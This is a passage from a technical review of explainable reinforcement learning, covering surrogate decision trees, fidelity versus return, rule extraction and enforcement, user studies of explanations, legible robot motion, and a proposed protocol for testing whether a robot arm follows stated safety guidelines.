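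One weakness of the formula is that it uses the worst available action, even if the tree is unlikely to choose it. If the arm could also open its fingers in mid-air, every mid-air state would get a large weight, although confusing "down" with "across" there would still lose only 0.1. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) handles harmless differences between actions more directly, with a rule-learning algorithm that accepts any action nearly as good as the best one. The algorithm needed only a few rules to describe an agent that plays a Mario game.

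VIPER also needs action values, which many policy-gradient methods don't learn. For these methods, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the policy's action probability. This measures how strongly the policy prefers an action, but that preference may not match how much a mistake would reduce the expected return.

### High fidelity with a low return

For policies with a limited set of actions, fidelity is usually the share of states in which the surrogate $\hat\pi$ chooses the same action as the policy $\pi$:

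$$F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\hat\pi(s_i)=\pi(s_i)].$$

For continuous actions such as torques, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the mean squared error and the correlation instead. As with probes, the test states should come from episodes that weren't used to fit the surrogate. It also matters which policy was in control when the states were recorded, because a surrogate can agree with the network on the states the network visits and disagree elsewhere.

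Bastani and colleagues give an extreme example in which the surrogate with higher fidelity earns less reward. An agent starts in the middle of a row of squares. The largest reward is behind a side exit near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the best policy on every square except the one with the exit, so it walks past the exit and earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right disagrees with the best policy on almost every square but earns nearly the maximum reward.

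Similar mismatches occur in practice. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted surrogates to a DQN agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. A decision tree agreed with the network on 78.0% of states but earned 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to score each action, agreed on 73.0% and earned 198.4% of the network's return. The surrogates were fitted only to states that the network visited, without the DAgger loop, which may explain some of the decision tree's lost return. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a surrogate with 82.9% fidelity that played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and another with 54.7% fidelity that outscored the original network in Road Runner.

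Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That suits someone who wants to replace the network, but a surrogate that earns twice the network's return is clearly behaving differently, so it is a poor guide to what the network will do. Liu, Chen and Tan argue nearly the opposite in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), objecting that VIPER's weighting favours return over agreement. They report that VIPER's explanations matched the network's decisions only about 40% of the time in one StarCraft II task. Their method subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the reward used to select surrogates, and they report improvements in both agreement and performance.

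A fidelity score also needs a baseline. Some of Qian and colleagues' networks chose the same action at every step, so any surrogate could match them perfectly. The features need meaningful names as well. Their Ms. Pac-Man tree tests 16 numbers from an image-processing network, and no expert could judge whether a rule that begins "feature 13 is above 0.81" is sensible. The spacecraft's features are speeds, angles and leg contacts, which people can interpret directly.

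### Distillation with the advantage function

VIPER has to query the original network about every new state, and sometimes only recordings are available. For that case, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, use the advantage $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which measures how much better or worse an action is than following the policy. In the example with the box, moving down at the rim has an advantage of −8, and moving across in mid-air has one of −0.1. Their surrogate $\pi_\theta$ is a linear formula that gives each action a probability. Training adjusts it to maximise

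$$\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\Big]-\eta\,\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term discourages serious mistakes, the second rewards close copying, and $\eta$ sets the balance between them. Unlike VIPER's weight, the first term depends on the actions the surrogate favours.

One test used a pole-balancing task with 100 actions, many of which exert the same force. Pure copying penalises the surrogate for choosing a different action with the same effect, while the advantage term doesn't. Copying alone came close to the network's performance, and adding the advantage term raised the average return and made it more consistent. In a second task, driving a car out of a valley, small mistakes do little harm and copying alone was enough.

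Dispoto and colleagues also applied the method to an agent that trades a financial asset. The surrogate's weights reduced to a short rule: buy if traders at the best prices want to buy more units than they want to sell, and bet on a fall if the reverse is true. The rule was profitable in a simulation without transaction costs, and they conclude that the agent had learned it. However, the agent's own importance scores were high for most of its features, so the rule may only summarise the part of its behaviour that a linear formula can express. The surrogate also never acts during training, so it gets no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

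### Partial rules and their enforcement

A tree has to give an answer in every state, even where the policy follows no simple pattern. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, extract rules only for situations in which the policy behaves consistently. They studied DQN agents in six Pac-Man levels and five driving simulations. Their method, LEGIBLE, works as follows:

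1. Record 600 episodes. For each action, a program searches for conditions under which the agent takes it (positive rules) or gives it the lowest value (negative rules). It favours features that strongly influence the agent's choices, and keeps rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of situations.
2. Extend each rule using an expert's knowledge of the environment. From "don't go north if there is a wall to the north", a quarter turn gives the same rule for east, south and west.
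3. Enforce the extended rules while the agent plays. If the positive rules that apply agree on one action, the agent must take it. Otherwise it takes its highest-valued action among those that no negative rule forbids.
4. Compare the return with and without the rules. A significant improvement means that the agent had learned to act well in one situation but not in equivalent ones.

Enforcing a version of the wall rule in all four directions improved the score in two levels, so the policy hadn't fully learned that walking into a wall is useless.

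In Pac-Man, 8 to 16% of the extended rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with 0 to 4% of random ones. The evidence from driving is less clear, since random rules did better in three of the five tasks. With dozens of rule sets tested per policy at the usual 5% significance level, some of these successes are probably due to chance.

They then combined the rule sets that had helped. The table compares the resulting average reward with that of the original policies and of policies trained twice as long.

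| Task | Original policy | Twice the training | Original policy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, full-size level | 1,591 | 1,552 | 2,014 |
| Same level without capsules | 785 | 796 | 1,195 |
| Highway, fast version | 48 | 74 | 194 |
| Roundabout | 361 | 499 | 777 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

The rules helped more than extra training did, though some of the driving policies were weak to begin with. Enforcing the rules is like using a shield, but the rules come from the policy's own behaviour, so the expert only has to supply the symmetries. Those symmetries have to hold in the task. Tappler and colleagues applied rules for changing to the left lane to right lane changes as well, which would be a mistake wherever traffic law treats the two sides differently.

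### Turning written explanations into testable rules

Many people would rather ask a question than read a list of rules. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, built a system that answers questions such as "When will you uptilt?" for an agent that adjusts the angle of mobile-phone antennas. A language model translates the question into a database query, which finds the recorded steps in which the agent chose that action. The rest of the system works without a language model:

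1. Predicates convert each number into a level such as "low" or "high". An expert can set the thresholds, or a small decision tree can find values that separate the agent's actions well.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar steps. Within each group, the program keeps the most frequent combinations of levels and notes which features have the same level in all of them.
3. A template turns these shared levels into a sentence, such as "interference is low and throughput is high", and joins the sentences from different groups with "or".

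The researchers also tried having language models write the explanations from the data, but the models left out information and made errors.

To test an explanation, the program converts it back into rules. Each condition votes for an action, weighted by the share of matching steps in which the agent took that action. If no condition matches, the program uses the nearest one. The rules can then control the agent, and the researchers can measure the rules' fidelity and return. The researchers also count how often the same condition appears under different actions, because a reader who sees "I do this when the signal is low" under two actions can't tell which one to expect.

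On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the rules agreed with the network on 73% of steps but earned only about 17% of the highest reward recorded. Terra and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in a few critical states. On the antenna task, rules with two levels per feature agreed with the network on 70% of steps and earned 98% of its reward, while a six-level version agreed on 80% and earned 91%. The six-level rules therefore describe the agent more accurately but would perform worse in its place.

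The choice of thresholds also affects whether the explanation is in the expert's vocabulary. In the researchers' example, an expert calls signal quality "high" above 13 decibels, but the agent's actions are easier to separate at 10. Moving the threshold to 10 can raise fidelity, but the expert will then misread "high". It would be safer to keep the expert's threshold and add a separately named level between 10 and 13.

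### Trees from neuron responses

The surrogates so far imitate what a policy does and ignore its activations. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, instead fit a tree to each neuron in a small network to predict the neuron's response from facts about the robot, such as joint angles and speeds. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "the back thigh is bent forward and the front shin is swinging quickly".

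A second classifier then learns the reverse mapping, from the neuron's response to the most likely path. It can translate a response into a description of the situation even when the robot's true state isn't available.

One of their examples is HalfCheetah, the two-legged running robot in which Yasui and colleagues looked for phases. In a compact recurrent network trained with PPO, one neuron's response rose and fell with the stages of the stride. Another responded most when the robot was about to trip or flip forwards, so it could serve as a warning. This network's trees averaged about four paths per neuron and two conditions per path, compared with about six paths and 2.5 conditions for the other architectures.

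These trees link activations to rules, but they need the same controls as probes. Only an intervention could show that a neuron affects the robot's actions. If two paths lead to similar responses, the second classifier can't tell them apart. Wang and colleagues also point out that their rules describe single moments and depend on a list of facts people chose in advance. The rules might therefore misdescribe a recurrent neuron that stores something from ten steps ago.

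### Explaining the network or replacing it

A common objection to surrogates is that they show how they themselves make decisions, not how the network does. For example, Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a network that played a simplified version of Pong, and both had a perfect score in 50 test games. A program that checks logical formulas then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree would miss the ball but the network would not. Someone using the tree to look for flaws in the network would have wrongly attributed this one to the network, and might have missed flaws it did have.

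Even if the rules always agreed with the policy, they might not describe how it chooses its actions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that two systems can produce the same outputs through different processes. The Pong machines that Danesh and colleagues reduced to a fixed sequence of actions are an example.

The usual reply is to use the surrogate in place of the network. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, argue for converting the whole policy into a readable one, because explanations of single decisions don't let people reproduce or predict an agent's behaviour. If the tree controls the agent, its rules are the real reasons for the agent's actions. Finding a flaw in the tree is then useful. Bastani and colleagues corrected the flaw in the Pong tree by adding one node, and the checking program proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses.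 They also calculated how far the inputs of a tree for Atari Pong could shift before its action changed, which took less than three seconds per state. For a neural network, the same calculation took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and didn't finish within an hour on a fifth.

This reply works only if a readable surrogate performs well enough. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree that approximates the original policy poorly also performs poorly. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 leaves matched most of the original networks but fell far short on HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Bastani and colleagues came much closer on HalfCheetah, with a return of 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but their tree had 9,757 nodes. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree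 Distillation* (2026) uses trees with about 1,800 to 4,200 internal nodes. A program can check a tree of that size, and a person can follow the 15 or 20 tests behind a single decision, but nobody could read the whole tree and know what the agent will do.

If the network has to stay in control, the surrogate can run alongside it. At each step, the system compares their actions and shows the surrogate's rule only if they match. This prevents an operator from seeing a rule that explains an action the agent isn't taking, though the network may still have chosen its action for a different reason. The disagreements are worth recording because they show where the rules need more detail or where the network does something the expert hasn't described.

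## Checking that people can follow the agent's decisions

A set of rules can agree with a policy on nearly every step and still be useless to the person standing next to the robot, who may not have time to work through it or may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Three questions therefore need separate tests:

- Does the explanation match the policy? This is fidelity, which a program can measure without any people.
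- Can a person use the explanation to predict what the agent will do?
- Does the person then do anything better, such as finish a shared job sooner or stop the robot in time?

People can read a surrogate correctly and still be wrong about the agent. Qian and colleagues show people a game state and a surrogate and ask them to work out the agent's action from the surrogate. Someone who applies a decision tree correctly every time gets full marks. But their spacecraft-landing tree had a fidelity of 78%, so even a perfect reader would be wrong about the network's action 22% of the time.

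### Simulatability, measured without people

A model is simulatable if a person can work out its output for a given input by hand in a reasonable time. Testing this with people is slow and expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses two substitutes that a computer can measure: how long a policy takes to compute an action and how much memory it uses. Time roughly corresponds to the effort of following one decision, and memory to the effort of reading the whole policy. The two can differ greatly, since a single decision uses only a small part of a large decision tree.

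The researchers trained neural networks on 16 tasks and distilled them into about 40,000 smaller policies. These were linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees that test weighted sums of features, and small neural networks. Before measuring the policies, they rewrote them all as simple programs in the same language. Otherwise, a network running on a fast matrix library could look simpler than a tree running in slow code.

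No type of policy offered the best balance of readability and performance on every task. More readable policies sometimes earned more reward than less readable ones. This is good evidence against a fixed trade-off between readability and reward, at least for policies small enough to write out as programs.

But the stand-ins measure the amount of computation, not whether anyone understands it. For example, they don't reflect whether the features have meaningful names.

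### Asking people what the agent wants

The most informative recent user study of explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025). Towers, Du and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and then ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every step it survived, so it tried to die quickly.

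The researchers showed 100 people game screens with explanations of an agent's decision and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation, giving 400 answers per type. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
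| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video clearly beat guessing for all four goals. The reward forecast worked mainly for the agent that was trying to die, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, participants who saw a map of the agent that was trying to die most often thought it was eating dots.

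People judged their own understanding poorly. They rated their understanding of the sentence almost as highly as their understanding of the video, but gave about half as many correct answers with the sentence. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 21% of the time. Asking people whether an explanation is clear therefore can't replace testing them on questions with right and wrong answers.

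The best explanation was also the closest to just watching the agent play. The study had no group that watched without an explanation, so it doesn't show that explanations help more than watching alone.

### Asking people to predict the next move

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, did include a group without explanations. Their method trains an extra model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward $c$, such as the goal or the dangerous objects:

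$$U_c(s_t,a_t)=|r^c_{t+1}|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s_{t+1},a').$$

Taking the absolute value of a penalty gives a measure of how strongly its source influences a state. With the researchers' setting of $\gamma=0.5$, an object with a penalty of 1 has an influence of 1 if the agent is one step away, 0.5 at two steps and 0.25 at three. If someone asks why the agent didn't go down, the program simulates both routes and averages each influence along each one. It might then answer that going down would take the agent past the dangerous blue obstacles.

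In the experiment, 81 people watched an agent cross a room with coloured shapes, some of them dangerous, and predicted whether it would go up or down. The researchers arranged the first round so that everyone was wrong. Participants then saw the correct answer, with or without an explanation, and made two more predictions.

| Explanation | People who got both predictions right |
|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 18 of 21 |
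| Average expected reward of each route | 14 of 21 |
| Heat map of expected rewards | 12 of 19 |
| None | 11 of 20 |

The experiential explanation did better than no explanation by a statistically significant margin, but its lead over the other two explanations was not significant. It also named the dangerous objects, which was the information participants needed for the next rounds. That makes it useful, but the test can't show whether people learned anything else about the agent.

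The influence predictors matched the agent's choice of action in only 72% of states. People could evidently make good predictions from an explanation that did not always match the agent's behavior, at least at the decision points chosen for the test.

Two other studies suggest the same. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) drew graphs of how the numbers of different units affect each other in a strategy game. For example, an arrow from "barracks" to "ranged units" means that having more barracks tends to lead to more ranged units. Eight experienced players predicted what would happen a few steps later, and they were right in 8 of 8 cases with the graph and 4 of 8 without it. The researchers reasonably call these results exploratory, given the small sample. One expert needed help to see that two arrows represented a trade-off and not a contradiction.

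In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered questions about a team of agents more accurately when the explanation covered how the agents' tasks depended on each other, including what was uncertain, than when it described only individual agents.

### When better predictions don't help

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested prediction and performance separately. Their participants played the building game Minecraft with an assistant that showed either nothing about its policy, a short phrase about its current decision, or the decision tree it was using.

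In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games and answered questions every two minutes. Both the phrase and the tree helped them understand how the assistant made decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their answers about the assistant's future behaviour.

In the second experiment, 30 people built a house with the assistant as quickly as they could. The researchers classed 13 as novices and 17 as experts by how fast they had built the house alone. The phrase made novices faster, but the tree, which had helped most with prediction, did not. Experts were slower with explanations than without them, probably because reading took more time than it saved. Participants as a whole still rated the assistant with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one with no explanation.

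Paleja and colleagues designed the assistant's trees by hand, and each had only four leaves. A learned policy might need a much larger tree, which would be even harder to read during a game. The researchers also divided the participants into novices and experts after seeing the data, so another study should check whether the difference between the groups holds up.

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) used a learned hierarchical policy to play Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and serve soup together. The system announced some of the agent's subtasks, such as "place onion in pot", to the human player in text or speech. These announcements came directly from the choices that controlled the agent, so they were much more likely to be faithful to its decisions than most explanations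 are.

Among 38 participants, the announcements did not significantly improve performance. Only people who heard spoken announcements felt a weaker bond with the agent. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that speech made people expect a real partner, which this agent couldn't be. It picks its subtask again at every time step and doesn't plan ahead, so it may not finish a subtask it has announced. Many participants were experienced gamers, who may have needed little help. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

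These games were fast, so reading or listening competed with acting. An engineer studying a recording after an accident has more time, and a full decision tree may be much more useful to them.

### Movement that reveals the goal

A robot can also show its intentions through its movements, which people are already watching. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two easily confused properties. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early. Legibility in this sense is narrower than legibility in general, which also covers why the agent acts as it does.

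Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the mathematics. They assume that people expect efficient movement, where a cost $C[\xi]$ measures how inefficient a path $\xi$ is. The most predictable path maximises the probability of the path given the goal $G$:

$$P(\xi\mid G)\propto e^{-C[\xi]}.$$

A legible path instead makes the probability of the true goal as high as possible, as early as possible, given only the movement so far from the start $S$ to the current position $Q$:

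$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q})\propto P(\xi_{S\to Q}\mid G)\,P(G).$$

Suppose two cubes lie side by side, 10 cm apart, and the gripper starts 30 cm away, midway between them. The cost is the path length in centimetres, and we assume that the gripper takes the shortest route from wherever it is now. If it heads straight for the right-hand cube, an observer who starts with no preference should be about 69% sure of the goal after 10 cm. If it first veers right until it is directly in front of that cube, the observer should be about 90% sure after the same distance. This makes the whole path less than 1 cm longer, but someone who already knew the goal would consider it only about 40% as probable as the straight path.

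The researchers' experiments confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict. Exaggerating the robot's motion too much makes people less confident about what it is doing, so Dragan and Srinivasa limit how far a path may depart from the expected one.

A policy trained to finish quickly is not rewarded for making this detour, so its goal may stay unclear until late in the movement. Researchers can easily test for this by stopping recordings a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the movement and asking people which object the arm is reaching for. A designer could also add a reward for making the goal clear early, although this requires a good model of what observers expect.

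### Whether to explain an opaque policy or replace it

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its reader usually doesn't know where. Rudin also argued that readable models often perform just as well when the data consist of meaningful features.

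One objection to relying on readable models is that they may be hard to read in practice. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* cites Zachary Lipton's 2018 argument that a deep tree can be harder for a person to read than a compact neural network. Another objection is that a robot with a camera doesn't start with meaningful features. A network has to turn pixels into facts such as "the cube is in the gripper", and that network remains opaque even if the rules that use its output are readable. A third is that an explanation of an opaque model can help with a particular decision even if it isn't accurate for every decision.

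The evidence supports parts of both positions. The large evaluation without people supports Rudin's claim that policies can be readable without performing worse. But its readable policies learned by imitating neural networks, so anyone who follows her advice may still need an opaque network during training. The influence predictors' 72% agreement illustrates her objection to explanations, but people who received those explanations still made better predictions than people who received none.

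The Minecraft study shows that a readable policy isn't enough to make people faster, even with perfect fidelity, since the tree on the screen was the policy itself. This doesn't refute Rudin, whose main concern is whether people can check important decisions, not how fast they work. A fairer test would give one group a readable policy and another an explained network that performs equally well on the same task, then compare how many faults each group finds. None of these studies did that.

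Until someone does, a readable policy is the better choice for checking in advance, provided it performs well enough and its inputs are reliable. If only an opaque network performs well enough, people should treat its explanations as hypotheses and test them.

### A test for agents said to follow expert guidelines

Suppose a company says that its robot arm follows three guidelines: move slowly when a person is near, hold the cube until it is over the box, and open the fingers at once if they close on someone's hand. Checking this claim takes three tests.

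**Compliance.** For each rule, the tester counts the episodes in which its condition came true and calculates

$$\text{compliance}=\frac{\text{episodes in which the rule applied and the agent never broke it}}{\text{episodes in which the rule applied}}.$$

Measuring rule compliance per step can be misleading. If a rule applies for 100 steps per episode and an agent obeys it on 99% of those steps, the agent will break it in about 63% of episodes, assuming mistakes are independent. Episodes in which the rule never applied shouldn't count as successes.

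The facts used to check for violations should come from the simulator or a separate sensor. If the check relies on the arm's own detector and that detector misses a person, the violation won't appear in the results.

The tester should also run an agent trained without the guidelines. If that agent moves slowly near people in 94% of episodes and the guided agent does so in 95%, the guideline has made little difference. The most revealing cases are those where obeying the rule reduces the agent's reward, such as when a person stands near the box for a long time, because training can gradually teach the agent to ignore the rule in these situations.

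Testers need to set up rare conditions deliberately, because a robot arm may almost never touch a hand in normal operation. Even with no violations in 300 independent episodes, the true violation rate could be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence).

Two rules can conflict. For example, if the fingers have closed on both a cube and a hand before the arm is over the box, one rule requires the arm to hold on and another requires it to let go. The expert should decide which rule takes priority before seeing what the agent does. The tester then creates many such situations, with different positions and speeds, and records whether the agent obeys the higher-priority rule, the other one or neither, or keeps switching between them. It also helps to include cases where one rule only just applies, because small detector errors matter most there.

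A program can find some of the conflicts in advance by looking for states in which the rules require incompatible actions. It can also count the recorded states that no rule covers, as Terra and colleagues do for rules extracted from explanations. A guideline test should put these uncovered states in their own category, because the agent is neither following nor breaking a rule in them.

**Spotting violations.** In the last test, people like those who will work with the robot watch recordings, some with a violation and some without, and say whether the agent broke a rule, which one, and when. One group sees the explanations and another sees only the robot. The score needs to account for false alarms, because a person who reports a violation every time will catch them all. Balanced accuracy accounts for them and would give that person 50%.

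Some recordings should show the agent breaking a rule, with an explanation that wrongly suggests it is complying. A policy that has drifted from its rules could produce this mismatch, and people who trust the explanation may do worse than people who are given none. The confusion over the Ms. Pac-Man agent that was trying to die is a reason to expect such mistakes.

If each person gives one answer, each group also needs about 80 people for an 80% chance that an improvement from 60% to 80% correct will be statistically significant. The groups in the experiential explanations study had about 20 people each. Showing each person several recordings can reduce the number of people needed, if the analysis accounts for the similarity between one person's answers.

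For a robot that people will supervise in person, the test should also run live in a simulator with a stop button. The tester can record how often people press the button before the cube falls or the arm hits someone, and how often they stop the robot unnecessarily.
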